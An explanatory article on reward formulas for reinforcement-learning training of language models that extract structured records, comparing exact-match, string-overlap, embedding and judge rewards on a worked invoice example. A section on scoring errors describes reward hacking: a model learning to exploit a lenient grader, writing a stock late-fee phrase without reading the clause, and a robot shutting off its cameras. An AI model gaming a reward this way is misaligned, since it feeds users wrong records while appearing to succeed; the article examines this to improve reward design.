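# Semantic-similarity and exact-match rewards for training language models to extract structured information

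## The extraction task and how a reward trains a model

Structured extraction turns a text or a document image into a record with named fields fixed in advance. An accounts department, for example, needs to enter the supplier, date and total of every invoice in a database. A large language model (a program that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time) can read the invoice and fill in the record. Capable models can do this from instructions alone. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) uses only prompting, but expects that smaller models would need training on the task to produce equally consistent output. In reinforcement learning, one form of such training, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

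The score, or reward, needs a rule for comparing an extracted value with the right one. An exact-match reward gives credit only if the two are equal, sometimes after standardising case, spacing or format. A semantic-similarity reward gives credit for closeness in meaning, which a program can estimate by comparing numerical representations of the two texts (embeddings) or by asking another language model whether they mean the same. String-overlap measures count shared characters or words without modelling meaning, though papers often call them "semantic" too. The choice of rule matters because training pushes the model towards whatever earns credit, even if the extracted record doesn't improve.

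### One invoice and two outputs

Besides the document, an extraction task has a schema, which lists the fields a record must have and the type of each, and a gold record, the reference answer for scoring. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) pairs 35 PDF documents with schemas and gold records that people filled in by hand, in JSON (a plain-text format of field names and values). The schemas range from 12 fields for sports results to 369 for the financial reports that US companies file with their regulator, and a single gold record with 369 fields took eight hours to fill in. Gold records also contain mistakes. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% annotation accuracy for its 10,656 receipts after several rounds of checking. Each receipt has 19 fields, so if the errors fall independently, about one receipt in five has at least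 one wrong gold value.

As an example, consider an invoice from a tool supplier and a schema of five fields. The table shows the gold record and two outputs that a model might write.

| Field | Gold record | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| supplier | "Northgate Tools Ltd" | "Northgate Tools Limited" | "Northgate Tools Ltd" |
| invoice_date | 2026-03-04 | 2026-03-04 | 2026-03-04 |
| total | 1250.00 | 1250.00 | 1520.00 |
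| late_fee | "2% per month after 30 days" | "after 30 days, 2 percent monthly" | "2% per month after 60 days" |
| purchase_order | null | null | null |

The null in the last row is JSON's mark for an empty value: this invoice carries no purchase order number.

Output A is correct in every field but words two of them differently from the gold record. Output B copies the gold wording but gets two facts wrong. Someone who pays based on B would overpay by 270.00 and think the late fee starts a month later than it does. Yet B is much closer to the gold record when the two outputs are compared with it character by character.

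### Imitation and reward

Training for extraction usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model sees documents paired with their gold records, and each update raises the probability that it assigns to the gold text, token by token. Reinforcement learning (RL) has no text to imitate. The model writes its own output, a reward function scores it, and the updates raise the average score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the two objectives as

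$$\text{SFT: } \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D for the training data, x for the document with its instructions, and π(y|x) for the probability that the model writes y given x. The y on the left comes from the annotators, while the y on the right comes from the model and has reward r(x, y).

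Following earlier work, Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward. The reward is zero unless the output reproduces the gold text in full. Otherwise it equals 1/π(y|x), so it grows as the gold text becomes less probable. In this sense, SFT is already a strict exact-match method because it tests the whole record at once. Outputs A and B would both earn zero.

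That is one reason for adding a second stage. *FinixDoc* (2026), which describes a system for parsing financial documents, gives a more practical one: serious errors are concentrated in amounts, dates, ID numbers and table structure, but a token-level loss does not distinguish them from minor ones. The SFT loss treats a model that wrongly leans towards "Limited" the same way as one that wrongly leans towards "1520", whereas a reward can be designed to treat them differently. Wang and colleagues add that SFT works on local token probabilities and often leaves records with broken syntax, or with line items that do not sum to the total.

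People also add RL because they expect it to generalise better than SFT. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, and found that models tended to memorise the training data under SFT, while what they learned through RL carried over to changed rules and scenes. For extraction, this is probably the weakest of the reasons, partly because a card game is very different from extracting data from an invoice. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also got comparable or better generalisation from plain SFT with suitable data, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that the experiments behind the claim differ considerably in their conditions.

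On receipts, Wang and colleagues found that RL after SFT modestly improved their 8-billion-parameter model. Its overall F1 score (which combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of existing values that the model found) rose from 0.7736 to 0.7950, although its score on line items fell slightly. Their 2-billion-parameter model's overall score fell from 0.6496 to 0.4466. Its reward rose at first during training, then dropped sharply around steps 220 to 230. They suspect that small models lack the capacity for this kind of training, but the two models also came from different model families, which may have contributed to the difference.

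### One step of GRPO

Wang and colleagues and *FinixDoc* both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. A step begins with one document. The model writes a group of G outputs for it, which differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities; *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question. The reward function scores every output, and each score r_i becomes an advantage A_i, which expresses how far the output lies above or below its own group:

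$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε, which appears in the version that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give, only prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model writes four records for the Northgate invoice, and the reward is the share of the five fields that come out right: 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6, so the deviations are 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. Their squares average 0.08, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.283. The four advantages are therefore +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (This divides by G inside the standard deviation, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does; code that divides by G − 1 would give ±1.22.)

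The update now raises the probability of the tokens in the first record and lowers the probability of those in the last. The two middling records contribute nothing. Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too abruptly. The first is a clip on the ratio between a token's new and old probability. *Extract-0* (Godoy, 2025) uses a margin of 0.2, so a token in a good record gets no further push once its probability has risen by a fifth. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference copy of the model.

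Every token of a record shares that record's advantage. The last record in the example has one correct field, perhaps the date, but the date's tokens lose probability along with those of the four wrong values. The correct date gains probability overall only across many groups.

The absolute size of the rewards, however, does not affect the advantages. Scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 yield the same four advantages as before, since halving the gaps also halves the standard deviation. (If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero.) Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tried to correct faulty right-or-wrong rewards by rescaling them, but the normalisation cancelled the correction. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so the size of the gaps does matter there. In standard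 GRPO, a reward formula controls the order of the outputs within a group and the relative distances between them.

GRPO also needs the model to produce some good answers already. *DeepSeekMath* found that RL raised the share of questions that the model got right by majority vote over several samples, but not the share for which at least one sample was right. The paper interpreted this as training making good answers more frequent without adding much new ability. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve through this kind of training. If a model never reads the late-fee clause correctly, there is no correct sample to reinforce. This is a good reason to run SFT first. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* gives another, which is that SFT stabilises the output format on which the later reward depends.

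### When the score is wrong

All of this assumes that the score is right. A false rejection is a correct value that the reward scores as wrong, as when a rule denies credit to "Northgate Tools Limited". A false acceptance is a wrong value that the reward scores as right or nearly right, as when 1520.00 gets most of the credit because it resembles 1250.00. Papers on automatic graders call these false negatives and false positives. These terms can be confusing in extraction, because Wang and colleagues use "false positive" for a value that the model supplies where the gold record is blank. That is the model's error, and the grader may well have marked it wrong.

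The gold record can cause a false rejection too. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) examines press releases from the international force in Afghanistan, where the gold data spell one province "paktya" in 197 of 4,822 items and "paktia" in the rest. A model that writes the usual spelling gets zero for that field when the gold record has "paktya". The paper's remedy is a short table of aliases inside the reward.

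How much harm do such errors do? Suppose first that they strike at random. Write ρ⁻ for the rate of false rejections and ρ⁺ for the rate of false acceptances, with a reward of 1 or 0. A right output then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{-} - \rho^{+}$$

With 20% false rejections and 10% false acceptances, the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Training still improves the model, but mostly more slowly. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion about random errors in their survey of 58 studies.

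Errors in extraction rewards are often not random, though. An equality test rejects "Northgate Tools Limited" every time. Gupta and Joshi call such errors systematic, and note that a model can learn to avoid or trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Avoiding a false rejection is fairly harmless, because the model just learns to write "Ltd" instead of "Limited". Triggering a false acceptance is worse, because the reward consistently favors a wrong answer and GRPO trains the model to give such answers more often.

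This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a stand-in measure becomes unreliable under strong pressure to maximise it. A common example, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes from a 2016 paper, is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so shuts off its cameras. An extraction model might do something similar with the late-fee field. If a lenient grader passes any text that mentions a rate and a number of days, the model can write the same phrase for every invoice without reading the clause. A single wrongly accepted 1520.00 is only a false acceptance, and it becomes reward hacking when training teaches the model to exploit the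 grader's weakness regularly.

### What "reliable" can mean

A claim that a reward gives more reliable records may mean that more outputs parse, that more values are correct, or that the model leaves a field blank when the document gives no value for it. A reward can improve one of these without improving the others.

An output parses if a program can read it as JSON and it fits the schema. Across 210 attempts by six leading models of late 2025, Ferguson and colleagues got valid output only 51% of the time. When they switched on constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema, validity fell to 37%, partly because the providers' systems refused some of the schemas outright. A valid record can still be wrong, as Output B is. On sports results, 90% of outputs were valid, but only 12.5% of fields passed. Some of that gap comes from strict scoring, which failed nested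 lists in which many individual values were right.

Blanks need separate treatment because there are two ways to get them wrong. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish omission, where the model misses a value that the document contains, from hallucination, where it supplies one that the document lacks. The Northgate invoice has no purchase order number, so any value the model gave for that field would be a hallucination. Wang and colleagues saw Google's Gemini-3-Pro fill in plausible invoice numbers when receipts showed none. They counted 516 hallucinations for Gemini and 248 for their own fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model, but their model also had 849 omissions, so it may have hallucinated less partly because it tends to leave fields blank.

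Training can target this behaviour directly. *Up to 36x Speedup* (2026) used SFT to teach its model to write "unknown" for anything absent from the image. Wang and colleagues built the behaviour into the reward, which gives 0.3 for a justified blank, −0.5 for an invented value, 0 for an omission, and up to 1 for a value that matches. They kept the reward for blanks low because a higher one could teach the model to leave every field empty. How much more to penalise an invented value than an omission depends on how the record will be used. If a purchase order number is missing, a clerk has to spend a few minutes with the invoice, but an invented number might match somebody else's order.

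## How exact-match and similarity rewards are computed

An extraction reward needs one rule for comparing each extracted value with the gold value and another for combining the results into a single score for the record. Papers usually name a reward after the comparison rule, but the combination rule can change which of two records scores higher. In the formulas below, v is an extracted value, g is the gold value, and F is the set of fields in the schema.

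### Equality and its looser forms

The strictest reward compares whole records and gives 1 if the output equals the gold record and 0 otherwise. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about medical images, uses this rule for final answers. The rule suits short answers better than long records, where one wrong value would reduce the reward to 0.

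Per-field equality gives partial credit for the record while staying strict about each value:

$$R = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\mathbf{1}[v_f = g_f]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 if they differ. On the Northgate invoice, Output A matches the gold record on the date, the total and the empty purchase order number, but fails on the supplier and the late fee, which it words differently. Output B matches on the supplier, the date and the purchase order number, but fails on the total and the late fee. Both score 3/5 = 0.6, although A has no wrong facts and B has two.

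In a nested record, "field" can mean several things. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), a model for reading Thai documents, converts charts to JSON and is rewarded on that task with an F1 score over key paths whose values match. A key path is a value's location in the record, such as "second line item, price". F1 counts the paths in both the predicted and reference records, so invented and missing fields both lower the score.

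Most exact-match rewards normalize values before comparing them. Wang and colleagues lowercase text and trim spaces, accept numbers that differ by less than a millionth, and treat 0 and an empty string as equal. The last rule ignores a harmless difference in format, but it also lets a model leave a total blank and match a gold value of 0. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to the scoring functions of a fine-tuning service the company is retiring, warns that an equality check gives too little credit when a model writes 1 for 1.0 or abbreviates a state's name. Parsing both values as numbers solves the first problem, and an alias table solves the second. Mapping "Limited" to "Ltd" raises A's score to 0.8 and leaves B's at 0.6. An alias table can't do much for the late-fee clause, which has too many correct wordings to list.

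A containment check, one of the string checks OpenAI describes, is looser still. It gives a score of 1 if the output contains the reference anywhere. It would accept a supplier name with the address attached, which may be what the developer wants, but it would also accept a total of 11250.00 when the reference is 1250.00.

### Overlap of characters and words

String-overlap rewards replace the yes-or-no answer with a fraction. Edit similarity starts from the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. A common version divides by the length of the longer string:

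$$s_{\text{edit}}(v,g) = 1 - \frac{d(v,g)}{\max(|v|,|g|)}$$

Turning "Northgate Tools Limited" into "Northgate Tools Ltd" takes four deletions from 23 characters, so the similarity is 0.83. The wrong total "1520.00" is two substitutions away from the correct "1250.00" and gets 0.71. *Typhoon OCR 2* gives edit similarity a weight of 0.7 in its reward for transcribing full pages, where one misread letter in a thousand should lower the reward very little, but that reasoning doesn't apply to an invoice total.

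Token F1 and ROUGE-L work on words. Token F1 counts the words that two texts share in any order. ROUGE-L, which comes from research on automatic summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If |v| and |g| now stand for the number of words, and LCS for the length of that longest common subsequence, then

$$\text{token F1} = \frac{2\,|v\cap g|}{|v|+|g|} \qquad\qquad \text{ROUGE-L F1} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(v,g)}{|v|+|g|}$$

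*SupGRPO* (2026), which trains a model to find and read words in images, uses the first formula as its reward for the text.

The gold late-fee clause has six words once the tokeniser drops the percent sign: 2, per, month, after, 30, days. Output A's six-word version shares four of them, but only "after 30 days" appears in the same order, so it scores 0.67 on token F1 and 0.50 on ROUGE-L. Output B's version shares five words in the right order and scores 0.83 on both. B's one wrong word changes the deadline by a month, but both measures give it the same weight as any other word.

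### Embeddings and judges

An embedding-similarity reward passes each value through an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(v,g) = \frac{e(v)\cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(v)\rVert\,\lVert e(g)\rVert}$$

Developers train encoders to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. "Limited" and "Ltd" should therefore get similar vectors, even though they share few letters. But texts can have similar vectors without being equivalent. Godoy concedes that "John Smith" gets a high similarity to "John P. Smith", although the initial may matter legally. Two clauses that differ only in specifying 30 or 60 days probably also get a high similarity. OpenAI made cosine similarity between embeddings available only for evaluating models, a restriction it does not place on its other text-similarity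 measures.

The idea of putting an encoder into an extraction reward predates today's generative models. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Document Image Understanding with Reinforcement Finetuning*, describe what they believed was the first use of reinforcement learning to extract information from documents such as receipts and invoices. Their reward has four terms with equal weights:

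$$r = 0.25\,r_{\text{string}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{location}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{label}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{semantic}}$$

The string term is one minus the Levenshtein distance between the extracted text and the correct text. As printed, this would be negative for two or more edits, so the distance is presumably divided by length. The location term measures how much their locations on the page overlap. The label term is 1 if the extracted text belongs to the requested field, 0 if it belongs to no field, and −1 if it belongs to a different field, for example when a model gives the due date as the invoice date. The semantic term is the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings from a multilingual sentence encoder.

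Their model answered by choosing a start and an end position in the document, so it could only copy text and would rarely have produced a correct paraphrase for the semantic term to reward. The term probably served mostly as extra partial credit for spans that began or ended in the wrong place. Semantic similarity is more useful for a model that writes its own text, because that model can paraphrase.

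A judge reward uses a language model to decide whether the two values mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues accept values that are equal after normalisation and use a 4-billion-parameter model to judge the rest. They prompt the model to allow synonyms and abbreviations, such as "Co." for "Company", but to penalise factual errors. A judge can in principle accept both of A's rewordings and reject B's 60 days, which no overlap measure can do.

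But the score also depends on the judge's prompt. OpenAI's guide includes a sample prompt under which the judge gives 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if it is somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. A judge that follows this prompt literally could give A's late-fee clause 0.5 because the wording differs, and also give B's 0.5.

The table applies each rule to one correct value and one wrong value.

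| Reward | "Northgate Tools Limited" (correct) | "2% per month after 60 days" (wrong) | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0 | 0 | Strings |
| Containment | 0 | 0 | Strings |
| Edit similarity | 0.83 | 0.96 | Characters |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | Words in any order |
| ROUGE-L | 0.67 | 0.83 | Words in order |
| Embedding cosine | Depends on the encoder | Depends on the encoder | Resemblance in meaning |
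| Judge | 1, if the judge is right | 0, if the judge is right | Equivalence in meaning |

### Extract-0's reward

Godoy trained Extract-0, a 7-billion-parameter extraction model, with a reward that combines several of these comparisons. It is type-aware, meaning that the comparison depends on the type of the field:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the output is not valid JSON or lacks a required field}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{|F|}\displaystyle\sum_{f\in F}\mathrm{FieldSim}(v_f,g_f) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

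The first line checks whether the record is valid. Cosine similarities between related texts are rarely negative, so in practice almost any valid record scores higher than any invalid one. FieldSim then scores valid records as follows.

- For strings, it is the cosine between embeddings from MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder. Strings that parse as dates go to the date rule instead.
- For numbers, it falls with the relative difference and reaches zero when the value is off by 100% or more. Godoy gives the rule in words, and the natural formula is max(0, 1 − |v − g|/|g|).
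- For dates, it halves with every 365 days of error, so a date that is Δ days off gets 2^(−Δ/365).
- For booleans (true or false), it is equality.
- For lists, it pairs up the items and adds the similarities of the pairs.

The number rule gives B's total 1 − 270/1250 = 0.784. The date rule also gives substantial credit for wrong answers. A model that swaps day and month, reading 4 March as 3 April, is 30 days off and gets 0.94. A date in the wrong year gets 0.5. A roughly correct date may be worth something in Extract-0's training documents, which are academic papers, medical literature, encyclopedia articles and drug-regulation files, but it usually isn't in accounts payable.

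For lists, the formula is

$$\mathrm{FieldSim}_{\text{list}}(P,G) = \frac{2\sum_{(i,j)\in M} s_{ij}}{|P|+|G|}$$

Here P is the extracted list, G is the gold list, and s_ij is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of item i in P and item j in G. M is a bipartite matching that pairs each extracted item with at most one gold item and maximizes the total similarity of the pairs. Only pairs with a similarity above 0.35 can be matched. If every similarity were 0 or 1, the formula would give the ordinary F1 score.

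Suppose the gold record lists three line items and the model extracts two, whose similarities to their best matches are 0.9 and 0.3. The second pair falls below the threshold and adds nothing to the score, so the list scores 2 × 0.9/(2 + 3) = 0.36. Without the threshold, the list would score 0.48 because the poorly matched pair would also receive credit.

Wang and colleagues are much stricter about lists. They score the similarity of two items with a weighted mix of three string measures and the cosine similarity of embeddings, whose weights they tuned to agree with human judgement. They accept a pair only if this score is at least 0.75 and the two amounts differ by no more than 0.05. A hammer for 12.50 therefore cannot match a hammer for 15.20, however similar their descriptions. Extract-0's list formula has no comparable condition on amounts.

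Averaging over fields also gives a list of 40 line items the same weight as the invoice date. *ANLS* (2024), a metric for document processing, instead treats the record as a tree and gives every leaf the same weight. If each of those 40 items has three values, the line items supply 120 leaves, and the invoice total becomes less than 1% of the score. Neither method gives more weight to the values where errors are more serious.

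Cosine similarity seems poorly suited to some of Extract-0's fields. Several schemas Godoy prints require the model to copy an equation exactly, but the reward compares sentence-encoder embeddings of the copy and the original. An encoder trained on ordinary sentences probably isn't very sensitive to a changed subscript. An exact-match test, perhaps after removing spaces, would suit these fields better.

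### STAR's rule for function calls

Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, train small models for function calling. The model has to pick a software function and fill in its arguments, which is much like filling in a record. Their similarity between an extracted set of arguments p and a gold set g is

$$\mathrm{sim}(p,g) = \frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\mathrm{keys}(p)\cap\mathrm{keys}(g)} s(p_k,g_k)}{|\mathrm{keys}(p)\cup\mathrm{keys}(g)|}$$

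The comparison s is ROUGE-L for strings and equality for numbers and booleans. Values of any other type must be equal as text. The sum runs over the arguments found on both sides, while the denominator counts every argument found on either side, so omissions and additions both lower the score. Extract-0 averages over the fields that the schema expects, so an additional field would not lower its score unless it made the output fail the validity gate.

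Ni and colleagues give two examples in which a one-or-zero reward would be zero. In the first, the model passes the correct web address to a function but leaves out a second argument, for which the gold call has a default value. One of two arguments matches, so the score is 0.5. In the second, the model writes "a4" for the paper size where the gold call has "A4", and ROUGE-L gives 1.0. The paper describes such outputs as semantically equivalent, but the second scores 1.0 because the tokeniser ignores capital letters. STAR's reward measures string overlap, and lowercasing both values before an equality test would also have solved the second case.

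When there are several calls, the reward pairs each one with a gold call to the same function, adds up the similarities, and divides by

$$|P| + |G| - |P\cap G|$$

Here P and G are the sets of extracted and gold calls. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix leaves out the subtraction, so a reward implemented from it would give a perfect answer only 0.5. For a single perfect call, the calculation would be 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, but the paper reports a score of 1.0 for the paper-size example. The formula in the main text gives 1.0 if the overlap counts pairs of calls to the same function.

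STAR penalizes invalid output more harshly than Extract-0 does. A call with broken syntax, an unknown function or an undefined argument gets a reward of −1, while valid output gets between 0 and 1. A valid call that is completely wrong therefore gets a higher reward than a nearly correct one with a syntax error.

JSON has no date type, so STAR's rule scores a date as a string. The usual tokeniser splits "2026-03-04" into three words, and a mistake in the year, the month or the day leaves two of the three matching, so ROUGE-L gives 0.67 in each case. Extract-0 would instead give 0.5 for a date one year off and 0.998 for a date one day off.

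### Scoring the two outputs

The table below shows how much these choices affect the invoice's score by comparing per-field equality with a mixed reward, which uses ROUGE-L for the text fields and Extract-0's relative difference for the total. Both rewards give full credit for the matching dates and for leaving the purchase order number blank.

| Field | A, equality | B, equality | A, mixed | B, mixed |
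|---|---|---|---|---|
| supplier | 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| invoice_date | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.784 |
| late_fee | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| purchase_order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The mixed reward gives the incorrect record, B, a higher score than A. A loses 0.83 points over two fields because of its wording, while B loses only 0.38 for two false statements. In a group of only these two outputs, GRPO would push the model towards B however small the difference in reward.

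If the total must match exactly, as in STAR, B scores zero on that field and its mean falls to 3.833/5 = 0.77, below A's. This change is easy to make and probably the most useful one in the example, but it leaves A only 0.07 ahead. If only one of the six words in A's late-fee clause had matched the gold clause, the two records would tie exactly.

Extract-0's full reward replaces ROUGE-L with cosines. A then wins only if the cosines for its two rewordings add up to more than 0.784 plus the cosine for B's altered clause. With hypothetical MiniLM cosines of 0.90 for "Limited", 0.80 for A's clause and 0.95 for B's, A would score 0.94 and B 0.947, so the wrong record would narrowly win. Slightly different cosines would reverse the result.

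The reward that Wang and colleagues use separates the two records clearly, as long as the judge scores correctly. A gets 1 for each of four fields and 0.3 for the justified blank, an average of 0.86. B gets 1 for the supplier, 1 for the date, 0.3 for the blank and 0 for the other two fields, an average of 0.46. B scores lower because it fails the equality test on the total and the judge gives it 0 for the 60 days. If the judge missed that error, B's average would rise to 0.66.

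### Thresholds, rescaling and baselines

The cosine similarity between two texts of the same kind tends to be high even when the texts disagree, so good and bad answers get similar scores. Researchers working on other tasks have tried to spread these scores out.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, train a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They set every cosine s up to a threshold τ to zero and stretch the rest over the full range:

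$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases}0 & s\le\tau\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & s>\tau\end{cases}$$

The threshold τ was set to the level the model reached after a short supervised stage, so that reinforcement learning would improve on adequate outputs and not amplify noise among poor ones. With an illustrative τ of 0.6, a cosine similarity of 0.55 becomes a reward of 0, 0.80 becomes 0.5, and 0.95 becomes 0.875, so the gap between the last two grows from 0.15 to 0.375.

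Standard GRPO cancels the stretching when the cosine is the only reward and all outputs lie above the threshold. The stretching matters when the reward has other terms. Zhang and colleagues include a term that checks that the output stays in one language, because a multilingual encoder might give mixed-language text a high score. In an extraction reward that averages over fields, τ = 0.6 would make differences in the text fields count 2.5 times as much relative to differences in numbers and dates. This could help or hurt, depending on how well the cosine ranks the text values.

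Thresholding and rescaling cannot fix a bad ranking, because neither reverses the order of two scores. For the late-fee field, ROUGE-L gives A's correct clause 0.50 and B's wrong one 0.83, so any cut-off low enough to accept A's clause also accepts B's. Edit similarity also ranks B's clause higher. B's clause scores 0.96, while A's cannot score above 0.81 because it is six characters longer than the gold clause.

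Subtracting a baseline can change the order. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, train a model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam. They found that cosines between explanations were generally high, so they average the embeddings of a random set of texts from their data and subtract each output's cosine with that average:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\bigl[\cos(v,g) - \cos(v,\text{average})\bigr]$$

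The factor of 4 brings the result roughly into the range from 0 to 1, like the other terms of the reward. Because the baseline depends on the output, it doesn't cancel within a GRPO group, and it lowers the reward most for generic answers. Suppose a specific explanation has a cosine of 0.85 with the reference and 0.65 with the average, and a vague one has 0.80 and 0.75 (again, illustrative figures). Their cosines with the reference differ by only 0.05, but the adjusted rewards are 0.8 and 0.2.

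Under this formula, the subtraction means that an exact copy of the reference no longer gets the highest possible score, which is awkward for extraction. If the gold clause is typical of its kind and has a cosine of 0.90 with the average, a perfect copy earns 4 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.4. A different clause with a cosine of 0.95 to the gold clause and 0.80 to the average would earn 0.6. This may not matter much for an explanation, since the model isn't meant to recite the reference. In a late-fee field, however, the formula would give an unusual wrong clause a higher reward than the right one.

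## What each reward formula encourages

Before training a model, a developer can work out what a reward formula favours by comparing the rewards that different outputs would receive. These calculations identify high-reward outputs but do not measure how a model behaves in training. GRPO makes such outputs more frequent if the model produces them, but a real model may never do so.

### Groups that teach nothing

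Suppose a model produces a perfect record 5% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a perfect record and 0 for anything else. The chance that a group of 8 outputs contains no perfect record is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Every score in such a group is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the document. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with equal scores are common even when the grader makes no mistakes, and that a GRPO variant called DAPO filters them out.

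A model can get most fields right and still rarely get a whole record right. If errors are independent across fields, a model that gets 5% of whole records right has a per-field accuracy of 55% on the five-field Northgate invoice, 85% on a 19-field receipt, and 99.2% on a financial report with 369 fields.

Scoring each field separately removes most of the problem without a similarity measure. With five fields and 55% accuracy on each, all 8 outputs get the same number of fields right only about once in 5,000 groups. Every other group has better and worse outputs to compare.

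In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem while training a 3-billion-parameter model to check claims against a source and write a structured verdict. Rewarding only the final label brought no progress in 350 steps. Scoring five parts of the output separately raised the model's F1 score from 64.9 to 69.0. They argue that larger groups would not have helped, which isn't true in general. At a 5% success rate, a group of 64 contains no success only 4% of the time, although it requires sampling eight times as many outputs as a group of 8. Their model started with a success rate of about 37%, at which 8 independent outputs would all fail only 2.5% of the time. Their explanation probably holds only if outputs for the same claim tend to succeed or fail together.

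That can happen in extraction too. If all 8 outputs word the late-fee clause differently from the gold record, per-field equality gives them all 0 for that field, whether or not their paraphrases are correct. This is the best argument for a similarity reward, which would at least give the 8 clauses different scores. But that helps only if it scores the correct clauses higher than the wrong ones, which ROUGE-L failed to do for Outputs A and B.

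### Guessing or leaving a field blank

When a document contains a value, an exact-match reward gives 0 for both a wrong value and a blank. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns more on average than a blank, so training will favour guessing.

Token F1 gives partial credit even to a guess that has no chance of being right. If the gold value is "30 days", the answer "60 days" shares one of two words and scores 0.5, while a blank scores 0. The problem is worse with longer clauses. "5% per month after 60 days" gets both numbers wrong but shares four of the gold clause's six words in the right order, so it scores 0.67 on both token F1 and ROUGE-L. Output A's correct paraphrase scores 0.67 on token F1 and only 0.50 on ROUGE-L. A model that has learned only the usual wording of late-fee clauses can therefore score as well as, or better than, one that reads the clause and rewords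 it.

Extract-0's rule for numbers also encourages the model to underestimate when it is unsure. Suppose a smudged total could be 1,000 or 2,000. If the model writes 1,000 and the truth is 2,000, the relative difference is 50% and the score is 0.5. The opposite mistake is off by 100% and scores 0. Writing the lower amount therefore scores higher on average unless the higher one is more than two-thirds likely. If the reward required exact equality, the model would do best to write whichever amount is more likely.

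Fields that may be empty also need a rule for blanks. Wang and colleagues' reward gives 0.3 for a correct blank, −0.5 for an invented value and 0 for a missed value.

To find the break-even point, let c be the probability that the model's candidate value is right and b the probability that the gold record is blank. In the remaining cases the gold record has some other value, and the candidate earns 0. Writing the candidate earns c − 0.5b on average, and leaving the field blank earns 0.3b. Writing pays when

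$$c > 0.8\,b$$

If the gold value must be either the candidate or a blank, then b = 1 − c, and writing the candidate earns a higher expected reward than leaving the field blank when c exceeds 4/9, or about 44%.

The table compares this with other rules. The token F1 row assumes that a wrong value earns 0.5 when the document contains a value.

| Reward | Writing pays when | If the field surely has a value | If it holds the candidate or nothing |
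|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, 1 for a correct blank | c > b | Any chance of being right | Above 50% |
| Equality, 0 for a correct blank | c > 0 | Any chance of being right | Any chance of being right |
| Token F1, 1 for a correct blank | c > 3b − 1 | Always, even with no chance | Above 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | c > 0.8b | Any chance of being right | Above 44% |

The reward of Wang and colleagues explicitly penalizes invented values, but it discourages guessing slightly less than plain equality with full credit for blanks. The deterrent is the gap between the scores for a correct blank and an invented value, which is 0.8 in their reward and 1 under equality. Their low credit for blanks does make it less attractive to leave everything empty. On a receipt with half its fields empty, that would earn 0.15, compared with 0.5 under equality.

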